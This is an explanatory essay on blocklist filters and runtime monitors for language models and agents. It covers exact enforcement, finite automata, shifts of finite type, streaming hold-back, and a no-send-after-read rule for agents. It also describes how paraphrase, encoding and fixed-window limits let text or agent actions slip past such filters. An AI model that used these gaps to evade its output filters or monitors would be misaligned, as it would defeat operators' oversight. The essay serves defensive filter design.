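# Banned-string filters for language models: what they enforce exactly, and what paraphrase and encoding let through

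## What a blocklist filter does and what exact enforcement means

A blocklist filter is a program that keeps a language model from giving its users any text that contains a string on a fixed list. The blocklist might hold swear words, competitors' names, or phrases that a legal department wants kept out of writing. The big cloud companies sell such filters alongside their language models. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that accepts up to 10,000 custom entries of at most three words each and looks for exact matches in both users' messages and the model's answers. Microsoft also allows up to 10,000 entries per list, but each can have up to 1,000 characters and can be a regular expression, which is a compact notation for a set of strings.

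In mathematics, the set of all infinite sequences that contain no pattern from a given finite list is called a shift of finite type. A standard method turns any such list into a finite graph whose paths correspond to the permitted sequences. It is therefore possible to enforce a blocklist without error, though doing so may not achieve what the list's author wanted.

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot for its customers and bans the phrase "guaranteed returns", because none of the bank's investments has them and a customer who believes otherwise may lose savings. Here are three things the chatbot might write:

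- "This fund offers guaranteed returns of 8 percent a year."
- "Put your money in this fund and you will be 8 percent richer every year, whatever the market does."
- "Be careful with anyone who promises you 'guaranteed returns'."

The filter blocks the false promise in the first answer, as the bank hoped. It passes the second answer, which makes the same false promise in a paraphrase (other ordinary words with nearly the same meaning). It also blocks the sensible warning at the end, because the warning quotes the phrase. Still, the filter applies its list correctly, since it blocks both answers that contain the phrase and passes the one that doesn't.

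### How a language model writes

A language model generates text in tokens, which *Context Collapse* (2026) defines as discrete pieces of text, typically a word, part of a word or a single character. "Understand" might be a single token for one model and three ("un", "der", "stand") for another. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and, given the text so far, assigns each token a probability of coming next. The software around the model then picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest version of this loop, which always picks the most likely token. Another common version picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities.

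The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

The vertical bar means "given". In an invented example for the bank, the model gives "guaranteed" a probability of 0.02 after "This fund offers", and "returns" a probability of 0.3 after "This fund offers guaranteed". The banned phrase then follows "This fund offers" with probability 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, or six times in a thousand. That is rare for one sentence, but a busy chatbot writes so many sentences that it is likely to produce the phrase eventually.

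People write blocklists in letters, but a language model produces tokens, which software then decodes into letters. According to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), models use tokens because token strings are shorter than character strings and so easier to work with. Different token sequences can decode to the same letters, so banning one sequence does not necessarily ban the phrase.

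### Three places to apply the list

The earliest place a filter can act is inside the generation loop. Masking means setting a token's probability to zero at a step of generation, so that the software cannot choose it. In the bank's case, the filter does nothing until the model has written "guaranteed", then sets the probability of "returns" to zero for one step. The other tokens had a combined probability of 0.7, which the software scales up to 1, so a word such as "income" might go from 0.14 to 0.2. In vLLM, a program for running language models, the filter sets the banned token's score to minus infinity, which becomes a probability of zero when the software converts scores to probabilities.

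The "bad words" setting in vLLM removes only the last token of a listed sequence, and only when that token would complete the sequence. vLLM can also adjust a token's score by a fixed amount at every step. If the bank used that adjustment to put "returns" out of reach, its chatbot could no longer write "tax returns" in the ordinary way. With either tool, the customer never sees a refusal. The model continues with different words, which may well be "guaranteed income".

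A filter can also check text as it streams from the model to the user. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* documents a toolkit for attaching such checks. By default, the toolkit collects 200 tokens, checks them, and carries the last 50 over to the next round, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. This is a fixed window, meaning that the filter examines a bounded number of consecutive symbols at once and retains nothing earlier. With these settings, the overlap ensures that any phrase of up to 51 tokens that spans two chunks still falls inside one window. A 52-token phrase running from token 150 to token 201 would be missed, because neither check would cover all of it. The overlap is therefore ample for a three-word entry but too short for a 1,000-character entry, which would typically run to a couple of hundred tokens of English.

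Operators who stream a model's output must also choose whether users see text before or after the filter checks it. NVIDIA and AWS offer both options but have opposite defaults. By default, NVIDIA sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check fails, the stream stops with an error, but the user has already seen the offending chunk. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default that holds each chunk until the scan is complete. Operators who can't accept the delay can switch to a mode that shows text immediately and blocks only later text.

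The last place to apply a filter is the finished answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe this in *From Judgment to Interference* as the conventional arrangement for programs that judge whether an answer is harmful. They note that the service must either make the user wait until it has checked the whole answer, or show the answer immediately and withdraw it if it fails the check, when the user may already have read it.

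A plain blocklist filter gains nothing by waiting for the end of an answer, because a listed phrase is complete once its last token arrives and later text can't remove it. A streaming filter for the bank's phrase needs to hold back only the word "guaranteed" until it has seen the next word. Filters that judge meaning have a harder task, because the meaning of half an answer may not yet be clear. Li and colleagues found that existing judges, trained on complete answers, tended to stop harmful ones late, so they trained a monitor on 29,000 prompts and answers with labels on individual words. It scored above 0.95 on macro F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) after reading the first 18 percent of an answer on average. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a filter that forecasts how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer will be. In the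 paper's tests on streamed answers, it scored 81.9 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for a rival filter of the same size. These are good results for a hard task, but a blocklist filter's task is so much easier that it can reasonably aim for no errors at all.

### Sound, permissive and exact

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines what it means for a filter to make no errors. The definition starts from a set of forbidden outputs, which for a blocklist is every text that contains a listed phrase as an unbroken run. All other texts are permitted. A filter reads an output and either blocks it or passes it. The filter is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output that the model can produce, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both.

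It is easy to make a filter sound or permissive, but hard to make it both. A filter that blocks everything is sound, but the bank could get the same protection by switching the chatbot off. Letting everything through is permissive, but it is the same as having no filter. A promise that nothing on the list will get through is therefore of little use unless the bank also knows what else the filter blocks.

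In practice a filter usually falls short by less than that. Suppose a filter for "guaranteed returns" could see only one word at a time. It could block every answer that contains "returns", which would be sound but would also block answers about tax returns, or it could allow the word and miss the phrase. Neither option is exact. A filter that could see two words at a time could enforce the ban exactly.

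The definitions need some adapting for the other places where a filter can act. A mask gives no verdict on a finished text, so the natural reading is that it is sound if the model can no longer produce any forbidden text, and permissive if every permitted text that was possible before is still possible. This reading ignores probabilities, so an exact mask may still make a permitted phrase such as "guaranteed income" more common than it was. In a streaming system, soundness depends on whether "output" means what the model wrote or what the user saw. A filter that detects every listed phrase just after the user has read it is sound only in the first sense, which would not be enough for the bank.

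Exactness is a much stricter standard than accuracy. A filter that misses one banned phrase in a billion answers is very accurate, but it isn't sound, because a sound filter can never let a forbidden output through.

A filter for a finite list of phrases can meet this standard by using a finite automaton, a very simple machine that has finitely many states, reads one symbol at a time and changes state by a fixed table. If each word is a symbol, three states are enough for the bank's phrase. The machine starts in a resting state and moves to an alert state when it reads "guaranteed". From there, "returns" moves it to a blocking state, which it never leaves. Another "guaranteed" keeps it alert, and any other word sends it back to rest. Amer and colleagues note that such a machine determines whether a text is forbidden in as many steps as the text has symbols. They use letters or other characters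 as symbols, but the same principle applies to words.

A finite automaton can detect patterns that a fixed window can't. With two states, it can record whether a certain word has occurred at any point so far, even a million words back, whereas a window covers only the most recent text. A list of banned phrases doesn't need this extra power, because a window as wide as the longest phrase, moved one symbol at a time, will catch them all.

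### The list and its purpose

None of this helped the bank with its second and third answers. Whether the filter enforces its list is a separate question from whether the list captures the harm its author had in mind. We can answer the first by examining the filter and the list. The second depends on what customers will understand and do, which we can't learn by inspecting the filter.

Sometimes a list of banned strings covers nearly everything its author wants to block. A company that doesn't want its chatbot to print a rival's name, for example, can list its rivals' names. Profanity is similar, since much of the offense lies in the word itself. Even then, the author has to choose the strings carefully. A filter that compares characters literally treats "Guaranteed returns" with a capital letter as a different string from "guaranteed returns", and does the same if the phrase has a line break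 in the middle. A filter that lets these variants through is still enforcing its list exactly, but the list is too short. The author must either add the variants or have the software standardize capitals and spacing before it compares.

The gap is wider when the harm lies in a text's meaning. The filter misses the false promise if it is paraphrased or encoded, which means turned into different symbols by a reversible rule, so that a reader who knows the rule can recover it. Adding more phrases to the list narrows the gap but may not close it, because harm often doesn't depend on particular words. Li and colleagues had trouble identifying harmful words when they labeled their training data. They tried two automatic methods for finding such words in harmful answers, checked the results by hand, and judged neither method reasonable. They then had a language model find the harmful sentences and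 labeled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful.

The blocked warning is the opposite kind of failure. Philosophers distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it, as when someone quotes a claim to reject it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected 1,826 pairs of a hateful or false statement and a reply that rebuts it. One post calls a vaccine an "experimental gene therapy", and the reply repeats the phrase to say that it is inaccurate. The longest run of text shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words. If the listed phrase falls inside that run, a blocklist has to treat the statement and the reply alike. Exempting text in quotation marks would not help much, since people writing informally often leave the marks out.

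In 2024, language models did better on these pairs, but still not well. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and about 23 percent of the replies to misinformation. Gligorić and colleagues reduced these errors by explaining the distinction in the model's instructions. Today's models are far more capable. A blocklist can't improve in the same way, because a sound filter must block a listed phrase every time, even in a rebuttal.

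Amer and colleagues argue that withholding a permitted output can do damage if the output was a warning or a remedy that somebody needed. They present this as a possibility and do not claim to have found a particular filter doing it. Their argument concerns permitted outputs, but it applies at least as well to harmless text that the list forbids by accident. For example, if a customer asks the bank's chatbot about a stranger's investment offer and gets no answer because the answer quoted the stranger, the customer is worse off than with no filter.

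## Turning a list of forbidden phrases into a graph

The three-state automaton for "guaranteed returns" is easy to find by hand, but one for 10,000 phrases that overlap and share words is harder. Guaranteeing exact enforcement requires a method that works for every finite list. The standard method turns the list into a finite graph and comes from symbolic dynamics, the branch of mathematics that studies infinite sequences of symbols.

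### Lists and graphs

A shift of finite type is the set of all infinite sequences of symbols that avoid every pattern on a finite list. Lind and Marcus's *An Introduction to Symbolic Dynamics and Coding* uses sequences that are infinite in both directions. For a filter, the symbols could be letters, words or tokens. "Shift" refers to sliding a whole sequence one place to the left. A permitted sequence stays permitted when it slides, because each ban applies at every position.

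Chatbots write finite text, but treating it as endless is useful because an endless sequence has no first or last symbol to handle as a special case. Lind and Marcus compare this idealization to using real numbers for physical quantities that people can measure only with finite accuracy. A real filter must handle beginnings and endings, but this is easier once the endless version is clear.

An edge shift is defined by a graph instead of a list. The graph has finitely many points, called vertices, joined by finitely many arrows. The edge shift is the set of all endless walks along the arrows, each written as the sequence of arrows it uses. The only rule is that each arrow must begin at the vertex where the previous one ended.

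*Perturbations of Shifts of Finite Type* (Lind, 1989) gives both descriptions as equivalent definitions of the same kind of object. A graph is easy to turn into a list. We treat the arrows as symbols and forbid every pair in which the second arrow doesn't begin where the first ends. A finite graph has finitely many such pairs, so every edge shift is a shift of finite type.

Whether the next word completes a banned phrase can depend on several earlier words, but the next step of a walk on a graph depends only on the current vertex. Each vertex therefore needs to contain those earlier words.

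### Banning "cut the wire"

Suppose a model's whole vocabulary is "cut", "the" and "wire", with each word a single token, and the blocklist has one entry, "cut the wire". To decide whether a word may come next, a filter needs to know the previous two words and nothing else. So the graph gets one vertex for each two-word block:

- cut cut, cut the, cut wire
- the cut, the the, the wire
- wire cut, wire the, wire wire

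Each three-word block becomes an arrow from its first two words to its last two. For example, "the cut the" is an arrow from "the cut" to "cut the". There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 three-word blocks, so the graph has 27 arrows, with three leaving each vertex. Following an arrow adds one word to the text.

The banned phrase is the arrow from "cut the" to "the wire". Deleting it leaves 26 arrows and all nine vertices. A walk can still go from "cut the" to "the cut" or "the the", but it can now reach "the wire" only from "the the" or "wire the". It can therefore still produce "cut the the wire", by going from "cut the" through "the the" to "the wire", but not "the cut the wire", which needs the deleted arrow.

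Deleting an arrow removes exactly the three-word combination on the list. To block that combination by deleting a vertex, the filter would have to remove "cut the" or "the wire" altogether, which would also block harmless texts such as "cut the the".

### The general recoding

The same construction works for any finite list. Let N be the number of symbols in the longest pattern, and call a block *allowed* if it contains no pattern from the list. The vertices are the allowed blocks of N−1 symbols. The arrows are the allowed blocks of N symbols, and each arrow runs from its block's first N−1 symbols to its last N−1.

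The theorem is that the shift of finite type defined by the list is a recoding of this graph's edge shift. A recoding is a reversible relabeling in which each new symbol depends only on a bounded stretch of the old ones. The short proof below is Béal's, from *Symbolic Dynamics. Lecture 2*, with a small change to handle patterns of different lengths.

**From a text to a walk.** Let x be an endless permitted sequence, with x(i) its symbol at position i. Replace each symbol with the N-symbol block that ends there:

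y(i) = x(i−N+1) … x(i−1) x(i)

Since x contains no pattern, each y(i) is an allowed block and so an arrow of the graph. y(i) ends at the vertex made of its last N−1 symbols. y(i+1) begins with those same symbols, so it starts at that vertex. The arrows therefore form a walk.

**From a walk to a text.** Let y be any endless walk, and replace each arrow with its last symbol. The resulting text contains no listed pattern. Neighboring arrows overlap in N−1 symbols, so the last symbol of y(i−1) is the next-to-last symbol of y(i), the last symbol of y(i−2) is the one before that, and so on. The N symbols of the text that end at position i therefore spell out the block y(i). A listed pattern has at most N symbols, so if it occurred anywhere in the text it would lie inside one of these blocks, but every block is allowed and so contains no listed pattern.

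**The two maps undo each other.** Converting a text to a walk and back gives the same text, because the last symbol of each arrow is the text's symbol at that position. Converting a walk to a text and back gives the same walk, because the N-symbol blocks of the text are the arrows of the walk, as the previous step showed. This completes the proof.

Both maps are local, meaning that each applies the same rule at every position, the first to N consecutive symbols and the second to a single arrow. In the example, "the cut the the wire" becomes the three arrows "the cut the", "cut the the" and "the the wire". Changing one word changes at most three arrows of the walk. Neither map uses later words, which matters because a model generating text hasn't written them yet.

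The theorem means that a ban on phrases of any length is equivalent to a rule about which symbol may directly follow which, as long as each symbol represents a long enough block of text. It requires a longest banned phrase, so it doesn't cover rules that depend on text arbitrarily far back.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and forbidden phrases of three words, the block graph has about ten billion vertices and a million billion arrows. The theorem shows that exact enforcement is possible, but a practical filter needs a much smaller graph.

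### From nine vertices to three

Most of the information in the nine vertices is irrelevant to the ban. For example, the vertices "the wire" and "wire wire" differ in their first word, but the same continuations are permitted after both, so a filter doesn't need to distinguish them.

Marcus, Roth and Siegel (2001), in *An Introduction to Coding for Constrained Systems*, call the set of all finite continuations from a vertex its follower set. If two vertices have the same follower set, merging them leaves the permitted texts unchanged. To find such vertices, they describe the Moore algorithm, which puts all the vertices in one group and splits groups only when it has to. On the example it takes two splits:

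1. Compare which words may come next. Only "cut the" lacks an arrow for "wire", so it gets a group of its own.
2. Compare which groups the arrows lead to. From "cut cut", "the cut" and "wire cut", the word "the" leads to the vertex "cut the". From the other five vertices it doesn't. The eight vertices split into a group of three and a group of five.
3. Compare again. Within each group, every word now leads to the same group whichever vertex it starts from, so the algorithm stops.

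This produces three states. A text is in the state "cut" if its last word is "cut", in the state "cut the" if its last two words are "cut the", and otherwise in a resting state. The following table gives the next state for each state and word.

| Current state | Next word "cut" | Next word "the" | Next word "wire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | cut | rest | rest |
| cut | cut | cut the | rest |
| cut the | cut | rest | **blocked** |

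The table contains the whole filter. During generation, the software looks up the row for the current state and masks any word blocked there. In this example, it masks only "wire", and only in the state "cut the".

### Building the small graph directly

It would be wasteful to create ten billion vertices and then merge nearly all of them. In *Efficient String Matching*, Aho and Corasick (1975) build a small finite-state machine directly from the list. They wrote the algorithm for a program that searched a library's citation index for many keywords at once.

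The construction begins with a tree. Each phrase adds a path from the start state, with one state per symbol, and phrases that begin with the same symbols share the states for those symbols. "Cut the wire" produces a start state followed by "cut", "cut the" and "cut the wire". Reaching the last state means the phrase has occurred, so a blocklist filter must never enter it. The other three are the live states in the table.

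The tree covers only the symbols that continue a match. For all other symbols, Aho and Corasick give each state a fallback, which is the state reached by dropping the fewest symbols from the start of the current match so that the rest still begins some phrase. Their example uses single letters as symbols and the keywords "he", "she", "his" and "hers". Reading "ushers", the machine reaches the state "she" after four letters and reports both "she" and "he". No keyword begins with "sher", so when the machine reads "r", it falls back to the state "he" and moves from there to "her". The final "s" completes "hers", which a program that started over after finding "she" would miss.

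The fallbacks ensure that the state always records the longest ending of the text that is also the beginning of a listed phrase. Aho and Corasick prove this by induction on the length of the text. A phrase is complete exactly when the text ends with it, so the state holds enough information for the small machine to detect every listed phrase without error.

For a blocklist, a state is live only if its text doesn't end in any listed phrase. This matters when one entry contains another. If a list contains both "he" and "she", the filter must block at "she" because it ends in "he", which makes the entry "she" redundant. Once the software has marked the blocked states, it can work out all the fallbacks in advance and store the result as a transition table like the one above.

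The machine has at most one state per symbol on the list, plus the start state. AWS allows 10,000 entries of at most three words each, which gives at most 30,001 states if the symbols are words. The last word of each entry leads to a blocked state, so at most 20,001 states are live, compared with about ten billion vertices in the block graph. The machine is small enough for any realistic list, though it isn't always the smallest possible. Two phrases with different beginnings and the same ending can produce live states that could be merged.

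Building the machine takes time proportional to the total length of the phrases. However many phrases are on the list, it then makes one move per symbol with a full transition table, or fewer than two on average with fallbacks. In the library program, a search for 24 keywords took 1.27 hours of computer time with the old method, which looked for each keyword separately, and 0.21 hours with the new one. Going from 15 keywords to 24 increased the old program's time by more than half and the new one's by about a sixth.

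The algorithm is still used with language models. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) applies it to the opposite task, in which a model may write only strings from a fixed set. Before generation starts, the software builds an Aho–Corasick machine from the model's vocabulary and runs it over the permitted strings to find which tokens are valid at each point. During generation, masking invalid tokens then requires only a lookup.

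### Counting the permitted texts

The three-state table also lets us count exactly how many texts the ban removes. We start with the empty text in the resting state, then use the table to work out how many permitted texts of each length end in each state.

| Words | All texts | Ending in rest | Ending in "cut" | Ending in "cut the" | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
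| 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 26 |
| 4 | 81 | 40 | 26 | 9 | 75 |
| 5 | 243 | 115 | 75 | 26 | 216 |

The row for two words lists 5, 3 and 1, the sizes of the groups that Moore's algorithm found among the nine vertices.

Let a(n) be the number of permitted texts with n words, with a(0) = 1 for the empty text. Any permitted text of n−1 words has three possible next words, which would give 3a(n−1) texts. The filter blocks one next word for each text that ends in "cut the". Such a text consists of a permitted text of n−3 words followed by "cut the", and every permitted text of n−3 words can be extended in this way, because neither added word can complete the banned phrase. The number to subtract is therefore a(n−3):

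a(n) = 3a(n−1) − a(n−3)

This gives 3 × 9 − 1 = 26, then 3 × 26 − 3 = 75, then 3 × 75 − 9 = 216. *Number of ternary (0,1,2) sequences without a consecutive '012'*, an entry in the OEIS (an online encyclopedia of number sequences), has the same formula and continues with 622 and 1,791. In the long run, each extra word multiplies the count by about 2.879, compared with 3 without the ban. This growth rate determines the constraint's capacity, which is the information per symbol that permitted texts can carry.

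The formula works because "cut the wire" can't overlap with a copy of itself. If the banned phrase were "cut cut cut", there would still be 26 permitted three-word texts, but there would be 76 permitted four-word texts instead of 75, as OEIS's *Number of ternary words of length n with no 000's* records. Six of the 81 four-word texts contain "cut the wire", because three begin with it and three end with it. Only five contain "cut cut cut", because "cut cut cut cut" both begins and ends with it. Lind gives a general formula that accounts for a pattern's overlaps with itself.

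He also proves that the loss in growth rate from banning one extra pattern shrinks exponentially with the pattern's length. A larger vocabulary also makes the loss much smaller. With 100,000 words instead of three, the same reasoning gives a(n) = 100,000a(n−1) − a(n−3), and the growth rate falls short of 100,000 by only about one ten-billionth. An exact ban on a three-word phrase therefore barely slows the growth in the number of possible texts. But this count treats all texts alike, and the ban may matter more to a user who needs the phrase.

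### Finite answers and dead ends

An actual answer has a beginning and an end, so the machine starts in its resting state, as the machine for "guaranteed returns" does. Starting there handles answers of one or two words, which are too short to be represented properly in a graph whose arrows are three-word blocks.

A text can contain no banned pattern and still have no permitted continuation. If an alphabet has only the symbols a and b, and "aa" and "ab" are banned, nothing may follow an a. The text "bba" contains neither pattern, so it is permitted in the ordinary sense of a blocklist. But it can't continue, so it doesn't occur in any endless permitted sequence. The only such sequence is b repeated forever. In the graph, the vertex a is a dead end, with an arrow leading in and none leading out.

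A language model under a mask could run into this problem. Once it has written "a", the mask sets the probability of both symbols to zero, so the software has to divide by zero when it rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

One remedy is to prune the graph before generation starts by deleting every vertex that has no outgoing arrow, along with the arrows leading to it. This may create new dead ends, so the software repeats the process until there are none. In the example, only the vertex b and its loop remain. The model can no longer get stuck, but it also can't write "bba". The pruned filter is still sound but no longer permissive, unless the operator only cares about texts that can go on indefinitely.

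The other remedy is to always permit an end-of-text token, which language models normally have already. After writing "a", the model can choose only this token, so it stops with "bba". This keeps the filter exact for finite texts, though an answer may break off abruptly. An operator who would rather lose some permitted texts than risk abrupt endings could reasonably choose pruning.

The mathematical versions of pruning remove more vertices than a filter should. Béal calls a graph "trim" when every vertex has at least one arrow in and one arrow out, and Marcus and colleagues call the same property "essential". A vertex needs an arrow in if sequences have no beginning, but a chatbot's answer has one. If the banned patterns are "aa" and "ba", nothing may come before an a, but an answer can still start with a. Deleting the vertex for a would block "abb", even though it contains neither pattern.

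A standard shortcut has a similar problem. Béal's proof assumes that all the patterns have the same length. This is harmless for endless sequences, because a short pattern can be replaced by all its longer versions. Suppose the three-word vocabulary has a second ban, on "wire wire". The shortcut replaces it with bans on "wire wire cut", "wire wire the" and "wire wire wire", because in an endless text "wire wire" is always followed by one of the three words. But a finite answer could end with "wire wire" and contain none of the longer patterns.

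The shortcut leaves "wire wire" as a vertex with no arrows out. Adding an end symbol there would let the model finish an answer with a banned phrase. The construction above avoids this by using only allowed blocks as vertices, so "wire wire" never becomes one. With both bans, the construction produces eight vertices and 21 arrows.

Dead ends are unlikely with a blocklist alone. A text reaches a dead end only when every symbol in the vocabulary would complete a banned pattern. Each pattern has only one last symbol, so this requires at least as many patterns as there are symbols. A list of 10,000 phrases can't produce a dead end in a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The risk is greater when a second rule narrows the choices. For example, if a form accepts only "yes" or "no" as the next word, two blocklist entries can cause a dead end.

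### How much text a stream has to hold back

If an operator only wants to keep the complete phrase from appearing, a streaming filter can show "cut the" immediately and stop when "wire" arrives, which leaves the user with a fragment of the banned phrase. To remove or replace the whole phrase, the filter must hold back any words that might begin it, as with "guaranteed" in the bank's case.

The state of the Aho–Corasick machine determines how much text the filter must hold back. It records the longest ending of the text so far that is also the beginning of a listed phrase. Let d be the number of symbols in that ending. If a listed phrase is completed later, any part of it already written is also such an ending, so it has at most d symbols. Everything before the last d symbols is therefore safe to release.

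In a live state, those d symbols are only part of a phrase, since a complete phrase would have led to a blocked state. If the longest phrase has N symbols, d is at most N−1. For "cut the wire" the filter never holds back more than two words. Here is what happens if the model, without a mask, writes "wire cut cut the cut the wire":

| Word written | State | Words held back | Words released |
|---|---|---|---|
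| wire | rest | none | wire |
| cut | cut | cut | none |
| cut | cut | cut | cut |
| the | cut the | cut the | none |
| cut | cut | cut | cut the |
| the | cut the | cut the | none |
| wire | blocked | the whole phrase | none |

The user sees "wire cut cut the" and none of the banned phrase that came after it. The "cut the" in that output is harmless, because the filter released it only after the next word turned out to be "cut". If the model had stopped before the final "wire", the filter would have released the two words it was holding, since no later word could complete the phrase.

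Some software always holds back the maximum number of characters instead of following the state. When an operator wants to keep a stop string (a string that ends the answer) out of the stream, vLLM holds back one character fewer than the longest stop string contains, which is 11 for "cut the wire" (12 characters including spaces). This is simple and safe, and for short strings a reader would hardly notice the delay. But with one of Microsoft's 1,000-character entries, a filter that worked this way would always run 999 characters behind the model. A filter that followed the state would hold back text only when that text matched the beginning of an entry.

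*llm-tokenizer 1.4.0*, a library on Docs.rs for handling models' tokens, builds one Aho–Corasick machine from all the stop strings. It limits its buffer to the length of the longest string, because older text can't be part of a future match. Another version of the code on Docs.rs compares the end of the buffer with the beginning of each stop string, trying every length shorter than the full string. This finds the same partial matches that the machine's state records, but the work grows with the number of strings.

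## No sending after reading: a rule that no fixed window can enforce

A filter can enforce a blocklist by examining a fixed window of text, because every blocklist has a longest phrase. Some useful rules can't be enforced this way. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages. If an agent has opened a confidential file, its operator may want to stop it from sending anything out afterwards, whether that would be its next action or its thousandth.

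The rule predates today's agents. Schneider suggested it in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) as a way to keep downloaded programs from leaking what they find.

We can represent an agent's run as a sequence of actions, each labelled "read", "send" or "other". The rule forbids every sequence in which a send comes anywhere after a read, so it permits "send read other" but forbids "read other send". A blocklist for this rule would need infinitely many entries, starting with "read send", "read other send" and "read other other send".

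### Why no window is wide enough

Writing the rule as an infinite list of banned strings doesn't prove that it requires an infinite list, because some finite list might also enforce it. To prove that no finite list works, we can compare two runs. Suppose a filter has a fixed window of N actions, including the one about to happen.

- Run A is a read, then "other" N times, then a send.
- Run B is an "other", then "other" N times, then a send.

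Run A is forbidden because it sends after a read. Run B contains no read, so it is permitted. The runs differ only in their first action, which is outside the window by the time of the send. In both runs the window then contains N−1 "other" actions and a send, so the filter must treat them the same way. Blocking the send would stop the permitted run, and allowing it would let the forbidden one through. The filter can't block Run A earlier, because everything before the send is permitted. The filter is therefore not exact for any N.

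The same example shows that no finite blocklist can enforce the rule. With N = 3, Run A is "read other other other send", and its three-symbol blocks are "read other other", "other other other" and "other other send". Each block also occurs in some permitted run, so a list of patterns up to three symbols long can't block Run A without also blocking a permitted run. Allowing longer patterns doesn't help, because the gap between the read and the send can be longer too. The permitted sequences therefore don't form a shift of finite type.

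### Two states are enough

A finite automaton enforces the rule exactly, because it only has to record whether a read has happened.

| Current state | Next action "read" | Next action "send" | Next action "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No read yet | after a read | no read yet | no read yet |
| After a read | after a read | **blocked** | after a read |

The machine is in its second state exactly when the run contains a read, so it blocks exactly the sends that the rule forbids.

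To measure how well a window does, we can count the runs of n actions that this machine permits. If a run has no read, each action is a send or an "other", which gives 2ⁿ runs. If it has a read, each action before the first read is a send or an "other", and each action after it is a read or an "other". That gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ runs for each of the n positions the first read can take. The total is (n + 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹. For ten actions, 6,144 of the 59,049 possible runs are permitted and 52,905 are forbidden.

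A filter with a window of N actions can catch a send only if at most N−2 actions separate it from the last read. The next table shows how many of the forbidden ten-action runs get past a filter that blocks every violation that fits in its window.

| Window | Longest gap caught | Possible blocks | Forbidden runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 11,567 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 | 3,656 |
| 5 | 3 | 243 | 400 |
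| 10 | 8 | 59,049 | 0 |

The ten-action window catches every violation only because it covers the whole run, so its table of blocks is a list of every possible run. It fails on runs of eleven actions, and a window of 20 would have about 3.5 billion blocks. Merging blocks that allow the same continuations reduces the table for a window of N actions to N states, which record how long ago the last read happened until it leaves the window. For any window wider than two actions, that is still more states than the exact machine has.

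To be sound, a window filter would have to block any send that follows N−1 "other" actions, because a read might have happened just before the window. It would then also block sends by agents that had never read a file.

### Sofic shifts

The two-state machine is also a labeled graph, with its states as vertices and its five permitted moves as arrows labeled with actions. A sofic shift is the set of all endless label sequences read along walks in a finite labeled graph. Every shift of finite type is sofic, since we can label each arrow of its block graph with the last symbol of the arrow's block. The read-then-send rule defines a sofic shift that is not of finite type.

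The difference arises because several arrows can share a label. In this graph, each vertex has a loop labeled "other". Someone who could see which loop the agent was on would know whether a send was permitted, but this can't be determined from the labels, however many "other" actions go by. If the monitor logged its state beside each action, an auditor could check the log with a window of two, by comparing neighboring entries.

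The even shift is the textbook example of a sofic shift that is not of finite type. Marcus and colleagues describe it as the binary sequences in which every run of 0s between successive 1s has even length, so "1001" may appear but "10001" may not. Its graph also has two vertices. One has a loop labeled 1, and arrows labeled 0 lead from each vertex to the other, so a 1 can come only after an even number of 0s. A window fails here for the same reason as before, because once 0s fill it, its contents are the same whether the number of 0s so far is even or odd.

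An agent that has read a file can never send again, unlike in the even shift, where one more 0 always makes a forbidden 1 allowed again. An operator who found this too strict could add a fourth action, "approve", that lets a human reviewer return the machine to its first state. The rule would still need only two states.

### Nested brackets

Some rules need more memory than any finite automaton has. Marcus and colleagues describe a related rule that a finite automaton can enforce with three states. The symbols + and − raise and lower a running total that must stay within three neighboring values, and each value has its own state. Similarly, an opening bracket raises the depth by one and a closing bracket lowers it by one. The depth must never fall below zero and must be zero at the end. If the depth may not exceed two, three states are again enough.

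Without a limit on depth, no finite number of states is enough. Suppose a machine with m states reads 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m opening brackets, starting afresh each time. That makes m + 1 inputs, so two of them, with i and j brackets, must leave the machine in the same state. If j closing brackets are then added to both, only the text that began with j opening brackets is balanced, but the machine either accepts both or rejects both.

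An ordinary program can check whether brackets are correctly nested by keeping a counter. It adds one for each opening bracket, subtracts one for each closing bracket, and rejects the text if the count falls below zero or is not zero at the end. Amer and colleagues place correctly nested brackets among the context-free languages, some of which finite automata cannot recognize. An algorithm can decide membership in any context-free language, so exact enforcement is possible for many rules that no finite automaton can handle.

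### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Actions can also come in matched pairs, like brackets. Suppose an agent must never close a file it hasn't opened, and must eventually close every file it opens. A program that checks the finished log can test both requirements. A live monitor whose only power is to stop the agent can enforce just the first, because stopping the agent doesn't close any files it has left open.

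Schneider proved a general result about such monitors. His monitor watches a program's steps and ends the program when the next step would break the policy. It can't use steps that lie in the future or runs that the program might have made instead. This restricts the policies it can enforce in several ways:

- Whether a run is acceptable must depend on that run alone.
- If a partial run breaks the policy, no continuation may repair it, because the program might end at that point.
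- Every violation must become definite after finitely many steps.

A policy that satisfies these conditions is a safety property, which means roughly that some bad thing never happens. By Schneider's theorem, a monitor that can only stop a program enforces safety properties and nothing else. The rule against sending after reading is a safety property because a forbidden send is a definite event that nothing later can undo. Basin et al. (2012) put history-based access control, in which permission depends on earlier actions, in the same class.

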